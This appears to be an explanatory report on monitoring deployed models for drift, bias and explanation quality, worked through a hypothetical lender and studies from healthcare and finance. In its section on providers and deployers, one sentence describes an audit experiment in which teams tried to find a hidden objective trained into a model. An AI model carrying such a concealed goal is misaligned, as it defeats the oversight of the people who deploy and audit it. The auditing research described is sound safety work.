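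Breaking down the ordinary performance report by group is largely enough to monitor bias in error rates and calibration, but it does not cover approval rates, which do not measure performance. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) also shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities, even if they represent the population well. If the data come from a selected sample, a comparison by group may be invalid without explicit assumptions about the selection. The lender has this problem because it sees outcomes only for the people it approved.

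Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to compare how much each input contributes to the scores in each group. Suppose postcodes raise the scores of many applicants in group B, but long credit histories lower them by the same amount. The approval rates could match those in group A, yet a classifier could identify an applicant's group from the contributions alone.

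In lending, the test can show a difference between groups even if the model treats everyone with the same income alike. If people in group B have lower incomes on average, income will contribute differently to their scores. A difference in contributions is therefore a reason to look at the inputs involved, but it doesn't prove discrimination.

### Disparities that change while the model stays the same

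*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs between subpopulations. The term can also cover other disparities, such as a growing difference in approval rates.

Suppose groups A and B both start with a base rate of 10%, a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. Group B's base rate then rises to 20%, while group A's stays the same. Because the base rates now differ, the two groups can no longer have the same false negative rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value all at once. Which of these measures changes depends on the kind of drift.

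Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse label shift within a group and prove that both error rates then stay the same. With π as the base rate, the refusal rate is

π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR

For group B, it rises from 12% to 17.3%. The result is different if an employer closes and people with good credit records lose their jobs. In the last column of the table, the extra defaulters are drawn at random from the people in group B who would previously have repaid.

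| Measure for group B | Before | Label shift: defaulters look the same as before | New defaulters look like people who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 88% | 82.7% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 66.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 69% | 56% |

Group A's figures stay at their "Before" values throughout. A lender that monitored only approval rates would notice the label shift within weeks but would never detect the other change. One that monitored only error rates would detect the other change but miss the label shift.

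In the most detailed study of fairness drift in practice, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used records of 1.74 million surgical operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by sex and for Black and White patients.

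In all three original models, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell for Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. The gap in that model's calibration between men and women narrowed, however, because calibration deteriorated for men but not for women. Differences in calibration by race were mostly stable.

These results support the third and fourth premises for bias, because tests on the 2013 data could not have revealed the later changes. They are weaker evidence of who was harmed. The models were already 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women, who had fewer of the complications, so a growing difference in accuracy does not necessarily mean that women were worse off. Davis and colleagues also tested many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, and describe the study as exploratory.

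A disparity can even change when no model is running. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied the assessments that determine each owner's share of property tax in Cook County, Illinois. The county reassesses a third of its area each year, so an assessed value normally stays in force for three years. Cheaper homes tended to be assessed too high relative to their sale prices.

In the county's southern suburbs, a home that sold for twice as much as another was assessed in 2017 at a share of its price that was about 27% lower. While the 2017 values were still in force, the difference fell to about 23%, because prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods. (Liu reports these figures as slopes of −0.46 and −0.38 on a logarithmic scale.)

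The county introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021, and it removed about half of the disparity there. The same system had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023. Part of the disparity there had already gone, and prices had just stopped rising in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so the new values in those neighbourhoods were too high. An auditor who saw only one of these areas might have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changes in the housing market.

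Evidence from lending is more limited. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that the gap in approval rates between racial groups varied from about one to three percentage points across test years, and changed most during a simulated recession. Recalibrating by group removed most of this gap, but a US lender could not copy the method unchanged if it meant using applicants' race to score them.

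### What retraining does to disparities

After the label shift in the example, the model understates the risk of group B's applicants, so a score of 8% corresponds to a true risk of 16%. A retrained model could correct this by using inputs that are more common in group B. With the cut-off at 10%, everyone in the group whose old score was above 4.7% would then be refused.

Suppose 15% of group B's creditworthy applicants and 10% of its future defaulters had old scores between 4.7% and 10%. Each month the lender would refuse another 360 people who would repay and 60 who would default. The lender would be 18,000 better off and its scores would be calibrated again. But group B's false positive rate would rise from 6.7% to 21.7%, and its approval rate would fall to 68.7%. If decisions for group A did not change, the selection-rate ratio would drop from 0.94 to 0.78, below the four-fifths mark.

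Davis and colleagues compared their original models with versions that they recalibrated whenever software detected that calibration had worsened for patients as a whole. This happened between two and six times per model. The effect on disparities varied:

| Disparity | Effect of updating |
|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Grew less than without updates |
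| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Men improved more than women, so the gap was larger in later years than without updates |

The last result is probably because men had about 91% of the operations, as Davis and colleagues suggest. An update that minimises the average error will mostly fit the larger group. These updates were only recalibrations. Full retraining can also change how patients rank, so it might have larger effects.

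A claim that an update reduced a disparity is hard to verify. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) simulates audits that compare the updated model with the original on the same new, labelled records. In one audit, which Ceross and Zhu picked afterwards as an illustration, the estimated disparity fell by 1.9 percentage points although the true disparity had grown by 2.1.

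Chance differences make a small disparity look larger. If a model's true error rate is 50% in both groups, and an audit covers 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, the measured gap will average two points even though the true gap is zero. If an update then raised the true gap to five points, the disparity would appear to have grown by only about three. Averaging more audits of the same size does not remove this error, but larger audits reduce it.

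Ceross and Zhu also ran 2,000 audits of simulated updates, each with 1,250 records per reporting period, and ignored changes smaller than half a percentage point. With one standard method of calculating uncertainty, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, three reached a wrong one and the rest were inconclusive. Another method gave 376 correct and 43 wrong conclusions from the same data. The lender should therefore decide in advance how large a change matters. It should also report each group's rates as well as the gap, because a gap can shrink when the better-treated group is treated worse.

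### Whether explanations can change after release

Explainability can need monitoring after deployment because a lender may update the model's weights, the explanation method or the reference, and any of these updates can change the reasons an applicant receives. Some people regard explainability as fixed at design, which would leave nothing to monitor. They are right about a logistic regression if all three stay fixed, since the same applicant will then always receive the same reasons.

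Consider again the applicant with one missed payment, debts of 8,000 and an income of 30,000, whom the lender compares with people who narrowly qualified. Suppose the mix of applicants changes, and the lender updates this comparison group:

| Input | Old average | New average | Effect on z, old comparison | Effect on z, new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.28 | +0.07 |
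| Debts | 7,500 | 5,000 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| Income | 28,000 | 20,000 | −0.02 | −0.10 |

The model still predicts a risk of 11.9%, but the main reason in the letter changes from the missed payment to the debts. Each reason is accurate for its comparison group. An applicant who received both letters would reasonably wonder what had changed.

Explanations can also become less faithful when the model stays the same but the inputs shift. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud detector on the first 60% of a series of transactions and applied it to four later periods. To test each explanation, Ozechi replaced the five inputs it ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the detector's score changed. A larger change suggests that the explanation identified inputs that mattered.

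The average change fell from 3.49% of the score in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative decline of 9.1%. Ozechi also applied the original model's explanations to updated models. Replacing the inputs listed in the old explanations changed the updated models' scores by only 72% to 77% as much as replacing those listed in new explanations. The old explanations were still much better than a random choice of inputs, but the lender would need to produce new ones after each update.

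The 9.1% decline is weaker evidence than the comparison with updated models. Explanations may have become less faithful, or later transactions may just have had more typical values, so that replacing them made less difference. The study also doesn't show that explanations can deteriorate while performance remains stable, because the detector's performance fell over the same periods. The study used one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

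The lender could track three things:

- **Stability of reasons:** It could produce explanations for the same 200 fictional applications every month. If the main reason changed for 30 of them without a planned update, staff would need to find out why.
- **Share of decisions with a valid explanation:** It could take a random sample of 500 refusals, correct the main reason given in each letter and run the model again. If the score fell by a meaningful amount in 470 cases, 94% of the explanations would pass, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.
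- **Successful challenges:** It could count how many applicants per 1,000 refusals show that a stated reason or the data behind it was wrong.

A low number of successful challenges may mean that the explanations are accurate, or that applicants received plausible but false reasons and saw nothing to dispute. Stable reasons can also be consistently wrong. The second check is the most informative because it tests the explanations against the model, but it needs an extra rule for cases where only a combination of changes would lower the score.

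### The proposal to measure explainability debt

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a single score for the share of decisions that an organisation cannot explain well enough. Each sampled decision receives a quality score for its best available explanation:

Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Confidence depends on how much of the prediction the top eight inputs account for. Agreement compares how SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, and stability compares explanations of similar decisions from week to week. The "explainability debt score" is the share of decisions with Q below a threshold, set at 0.75 in the case study.

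Pathak reports testing the method for 12 months on one real system, an unnamed company's fraud detector that handled 50,000 transactions a day. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the detector's accuracy remained stable. If this result is correct, it would be good evidence that explanations can deteriorate unnoticed, and better evidence than Ozechi's.

But the reported figures are inconsistent. Pathak says the score crossed its alert threshold of 0.25 in week 52, although the score that week was 0.23. The paper gives a rate of increase of 0.008 a week, which would have taken the score past 0.25 after about 18 weeks, but the scores in its table imply a rate of about 0.002. The claim that the method predicted the breach six months ahead therefore has little support.

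The score also does not directly measure faithfulness, since two methods can produce the same misleading explanation every week. Pathak, who has applied for a patent on parts of the method, presents it as a way to show compliance with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. But even a low (good) score would not show that a deployer had the information Article 13 requires. Pathak also says that enforcement began in August 2026, but the EU had already postponed those requirements.

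Tracking the share of decisions with an adequate explanation is still useful. Pathak found the worst scores among transactions above $10,000, which is a good reason to report important types of decision separately. Until someone else tests the combined score on other systems, the lender would do better to rerun the model and count how many stated reasons pass.

### Changes in explanations as a sign of drift

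Some researchers use explanations to detect drift. *Explanation Shift* (2022) defines a shift as the distance between two sets of Shapley values,

d(S(f, X), S(f, X′))

where f is the model, X and X′ are the old and new inputs, and S calculates the Shapley values. One attraction is that the method can ignore irrelevant changes. If more applicants start to use a certain brand of phone but the model doesn't use that information, the values need not change.

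Like other checks that use no labels, the method misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because Shapley values depend only on the model and its inputs.

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) tested the approach on 82,402 emergency visits to a hospital in Southampton, England. They trained a model on visits before the pandemic to predict which patients the hospital would admit. Its AUROC was 0.856 on later pre-pandemic visits and 0.826 on visits during the pandemic. They also calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions each week.

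In March 2020, breathing rate and the way patients arrived became more important to the predictions before the weekly AUROC had fallen by a statistically significant amount, so the explanations gave an earlier warning. But simpler measures changed at the same time, including the number of visits and the share of patients who walked in. Breathing rate had also become more important in December 2019, possibly because of flu, when the model was still performing normally. If the hospital had retrained the model after every such change, it would have done so unnecessarily. The study covers one sudden, unusually large event, so it doesn't establish how well the method detects gradual drift.

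Explanations can also remain stable while a model's false positive rate rises sharply. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added artificial noise to the ages and races in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The model's false positive rate rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the other group, although overall accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each. The Shapley-based explanations changed little, and age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the noise was added.

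The gap between the two groups' false positive rates grew from 27.7 to 34.2 percentage points, but the ratio between the rates fell from 3.7 to 1.9. Whether bias worsened therefore depends on the measure, but both groups received many more wrongful high-risk ratings. A lender that treated stable explanations as evidence against drift or bias could miss a change like this.

Zafar and colleagues propose combining several signals and raising an alarm if any of them changes. Their system raised an alarm in all 22 tests, including one in which the model's AUROC fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%. None of the tests used unchanged data, so the results do not show how often the system would raise a false alarm. The system also would not detect bias directly, because they calculated the false positive rates afterwards, using labels that a lender would not yet have.

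## Who monitors, when to act and what to do

An alarm is useful only if someone can find its cause and has the authority to act on it. This is difficult when the people who understand the model and the people who see its results work for different organisations.

### What providers and deployers each know

The provider of the lender's letter-drafting tool knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and when it last changed the model. The lender knows what the applications and letters contained and which applicants complained. If the letters stopped explaining how to appeal just after the provider updated the model, the lender could notice within days without knowing about the update, and the provider normally wouldn't see the letters.

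A 2024 transparency index, cited by Rao and colleagues in NIST's monitoring report, describes the same gap from the provider's side. Developers of general-purpose models do not know how people use their models unless deployers collect that information and pass it on.

Rare faults are easy to miss when nobody pools information. Suppose 20 lenders use the tool and an update makes it invent a reason in 1% of letters. If each lender checks 50 letters a week, 12 will probably find no errors in the first week, and most of the others will find only one, which they may dismiss as a fluke. If the provider collected all 1,000 results, it would see about ten errors and could connect them with its update.

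Several obstacles limit sharing. Logs may contain personal data that a deployer cannot legally pass on without consent, and providers often promise business customers confidentiality. Companies also worry about lawsuits and about exposing trade secrets. A deployer that wants to disclose a fault may not know where to report it. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure whether to report odd model behaviour through the same channels as security flaws, and the existing databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria.

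More data from the deployer cannot always make up for a lack of access to the model. In one experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, teams tried to find a hidden objective that developers had trained into a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

A deployer can close part of the gap by contract. The lender could require the provider to announce updates in advance, identify the version used for each letter and disclose test results by group. In return, the lender could send the provider examples of faulty letters with personal details removed. These terms would not cover staff who use AI tools through personal accounts, a problem workshop participants also raised.

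The lender built its own credit model, so it has no outside provider to ask. It could still have the same gap internally if its data scientists never see the complaints and its complaints staff are never told when the model is updated.

### Practical barriers

Many of the obstacles Rao and colleagues recorded are organisational. Participants asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline before launch, and wanted agreed limits on how far a system could deviate before someone had to act. One said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring detected an anomaly.

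Cost was another common complaint, particularly for systems that carry out long tasks on their own or need people to check their output. Organisations also had trouble hiring experts and training existing staff. One participant warned that teams with too few experts could become overconfident because they may not know which measures they have left out.

Incentives can also discourage monitoring. Customers may not want to pay for it, and companies under competitive pressure may prefer to release products quickly. An organisation that reports an incident risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers judged the lender's monitoring team by how few alerts it raised, the team could score well by raising the alert thresholds.

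These findings identify obstacles without establishing how many organisations face each one.

### Setting an alert threshold

To set a threshold, the lender has to weigh the cost of missing a problem against the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability of a real problem given the latest figures, L the loss from missing it for another month and c the cost of a false alarm. An investigation is worthwhile if

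pL > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (c + L)

Suppose a false alarm costs the lender 3,000 in staff time. A rise in the default rate from 5% to 5.75% among its 8,000 monthly loans would mean 60 extra defaults. Each costs 1,000, because the lender loses 900 instead of gaining 100. If prompt action would prevent all 60, the avoidable loss, L, is 60,000, and the lender should investigate whenever the probability of a real problem is above about 5%, rather than wait until it is fairly sure.

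The best threshold also depends on how common such problems are. The table assumes a default rate of 5.75% in 2% of months and 5% in the rest.

| Defaults that trigger an alert | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of missing a real problem | Expected cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 (5.25%) | 15% | 3% | 480 |
| 435 (5.44%) | 4% | 12% | 240 |
| 460 (5.75%) | 0.1% | 50% | 600 |
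| 560 (7%) | Almost zero | Almost 100% | 1,200 |

The last row, the two-point gap in the lender's risk register, is the most expensive of the four. The cheapest threshold is about 435 defaults. This assumes that problems occur in 2% of months, which is a guess, but raising it to 10% would only lower the best threshold to about 424.

This calculation works less well for bias and explanations because applicants bear most of the harm. Wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant costs the lender 100, but the applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. A misleading refusal letter may cost the lender nothing unless somebody challenges it. A lender that counted only its own losses would therefore set these thresholds too high.

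False alarms also add up across measures. If the lender checks 50 measures every month, it makes 600 checks a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate and no real problems, it can expect 30 false alarms a year, which would cost 90,000 to investigate. At a 1% rate, it can expect six, which would cost 18,000.

The stricter rate also makes real problems harder to detect. If the default rate rose to 5.75%, the chance of an alert in any one month would be 76% instead of 91%. But most real problems last longer than a month, and the chance of at least one alert within two months would still be 94%. The 1% rate is therefore reasonable for most of the 50 measures, with a more sensitive threshold for the few where a month's delay would do serious harm.

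### Choosing a response

The lender should decide in advance how to respond to each alert and who can order the response. The table lists six responses, roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Response | Drift | Bias | Poor explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Check the data feeds, then the mix of applicants, then outcomes | Check whether chance could explain the gap, then look for the inputs behind it | Correct the stated reason and run the model again |
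| Add human review | Helps with applications near the cut-off | Helps if reviewers do not share the model's bias | Helps if reviewers can test the reasons themselves |
| Recalibrate | Suits a change in the overall default rate | May narrow or widen the gap | Does not help |
| Retrain | Suits a change in which borrowers default | Helps if the old data were unrepresentative, but not if the labels are misleading | Does not help by itself |
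| Roll back to an earlier version | Suits a faulty update, but not a change in the world | Suits a disparity that began with an update | Suits reasons that became wrong after an update |
| Suspend the model | Needed if losses are large and nobody has found the cause | Needed if the disparity is probably unlawful or does serious harm | Needed if the lender cannot otherwise give the accurate reasons it owes applicants |

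Investigation should come before recalibration or retraining, because a lender that retrained on data from a broken feed would build the fault into the new model. But sometimes a model has to be suspended before the investigation. If recorded incomes suddenly fell to zero, the lender would have good reason to stop automated decisions that day and look for the cause afterwards.

Retraining fits a model's predictions to newer outcomes but does not change the method that produces the explanations. For example, the applicant with a low income and a thin credit file had a score of 45%, which would have been 15% with either problem alone or 5% with neither. If retraining changed these figures to 50%, 16% and 5%, the new scores might be more accurate, but Shapley values would attribute 22.5 points to each problem, although correcting either one would lower the score by 34 points. The letter would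 be as misleading as before. To fix it, the lender would have to change the explanation method, test each reason against the model or switch to a simpler model.

Suspending a model is expensive unless the lender has prepared an alternative. If a loan officer needs half an hour per application, 10,000 applications a month would take 5,000 hours, or about 33 full-time staff. Reviewing only refusals would be much cheaper. With the invented figures for groups A and B, the model refuses 1,560 people a month, so about five people could check them all. This would work for faults that cause wrongful refusals or bad explanations, but not for faults that make the model approve people who cannot repay.

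People who decide in place of a model can be biased too. Amsterdam's welfare caseworkers, for example, had shown disparities in their decisions. The lender should therefore measure its loan officers' decisions the same way it measures the model's.

### Approving updates in advance

Regulators that approve a specific version of a model have to decide which updates need a new approval. Requiring approval for every update gives developers a reason to leave an outdated model in use, but if no update requires it, the approved version soon stops being the one people use.

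For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can also submit a plan for later changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the intended changes
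- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the standards each update must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

The maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every year on recent patients. The protocol could require an AUROC of at least 0.80 on data not used in training, and no significant decline in performance for women or men. The company would not release a version that failed either test. If it wanted the model to predict heart failure as well, it would need to submit a separate application, because it cannot use the plan to change what the device is for.

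Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can choose whether to submit a plan. A plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw. Authorising an update procedure also does not ensure that anyone notices when the current version has deteriorated.

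Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change that the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment does not count as a "substantial modification", so it does not require a new assessment. But the check on the plan is weaker for credit models, because their providers carry out the assessment themselves.

A lender could adopt the same approach without a regulator. Its risk committee might approve yearly retraining in advance, provided the new model is better calibrated, keeps the selection-rate ratio above 0.8 and gives reasons that pass the rerun test in at least 94% of sampled refusals. Under this plan, the model retrained after group B's label shift would have gone to the committee instead of straight into use, because its ratio was 0.78.

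### What hospitals and financial firms do

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses survey responses from 1,587 hospitals with such models to examine whether they had evaluated the models on their own data.

| Type of evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
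|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their predictive AI models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. News reports often give lower figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports 61% and 44%, citing a University of Minnesota School of Public Health study. That study used the 2023 survey, and its results are close to Chang and colleagues' figures for all or most models that year.

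Most hospitals that did not report any testing answered "don't know", and very few said that they did none. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, but someone else may have been responsible for testing, since 74% of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating models. Sharing responsibility can provide independent checks, but it can also mean that nobody knows about all the testing.

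Resources also seem to affect whether hospitals check their models after launch. Of hospitals in a larger system, 62% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The Minnesota researchers also found that hospitals using models for billing were less likely to report local tests than those using them to predict risks to inpatients. They suggested that hospitals may wrongly regard administrative uses as less risky. Billing was also the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2023 to 61% in 2024.

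These numbers probably overstate how much continuous monitoring takes place. Hospitals reported on themselves, only 51% responded, and a single check after launch would count as "evaluation or monitoring". The survey had no questions about explanations. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification in the responsible use of AI in June 2026, and this may provide more detailed evidence. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the certification's standards include monitoring and validating safety performance.

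UK financial firms report a larger gap between policy and practice. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 respondents, 105 completed the full questionnaire. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94% of those 105 had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews.

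Firms also depend more on outside suppliers. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' safety assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the *Financial Times*.

It is unclear whether firms' understanding has improved. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that, in the 2024 survey of 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. That question covered all the AI they used, while the 24% concerns third-party systems. The regulators also warn against direct comparisons because the respondents and the survey's scope changed.

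### Whether monitoring becomes paperwork

Alsayed (2026) says in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that many organisations track fairness and performance on dashboards but have no procedure for restricting or reassessing a model when the figures deteriorate. Alsayed proposes giving each system a readiness classification tied to set levels of escalation. Linking results to actions is sensible, but Alsayed works for an AI assurance firm and tested the proposal on facial recognition, not on decisions in a working organisation.

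Caputo makes a broader version of this criticism about US government. Courts often cannot judge the substance of a technical decision, so they check whether the agency followed the right procedure, and over time these procedures have become a burden. Revising one number in the standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight need not grow as fast as the number of decisions.

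The gap between policies and monitoring at UK financial firms supports the criticism. New York City's hiring law also supports it, because an employer can comply whatever the yearly audit finds.

But monitoring has also caught faults. Amsterdam ended its welfare-fraud project after the live pilot revealed new disparities, and University of Michigan researchers found that the Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases. In both places, people checked the model against what happened to real applicants or patients. The Michigan study was a research project, however, so it is better evidence for checking outcomes than for routine monitoring.

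These are individual cases, and organisations are more likely to publish a fault they found than one they missed, so the cases do not show how often monitoring finds problems or whether it is worth its cost. Answering those questions would require comparing similar organisations with and without monitoring.

The lender can test its monitoring with a drill. It could set the recorded income of 5% of applicants to zero in a copy of the live data, run the copy through its monitoring system and time how long a warning takes to reach someone with the authority to suspend the model. It could run similar drills by putting false reasons in copies of some refusal letters or lowering group B's approval rate in the copied data.
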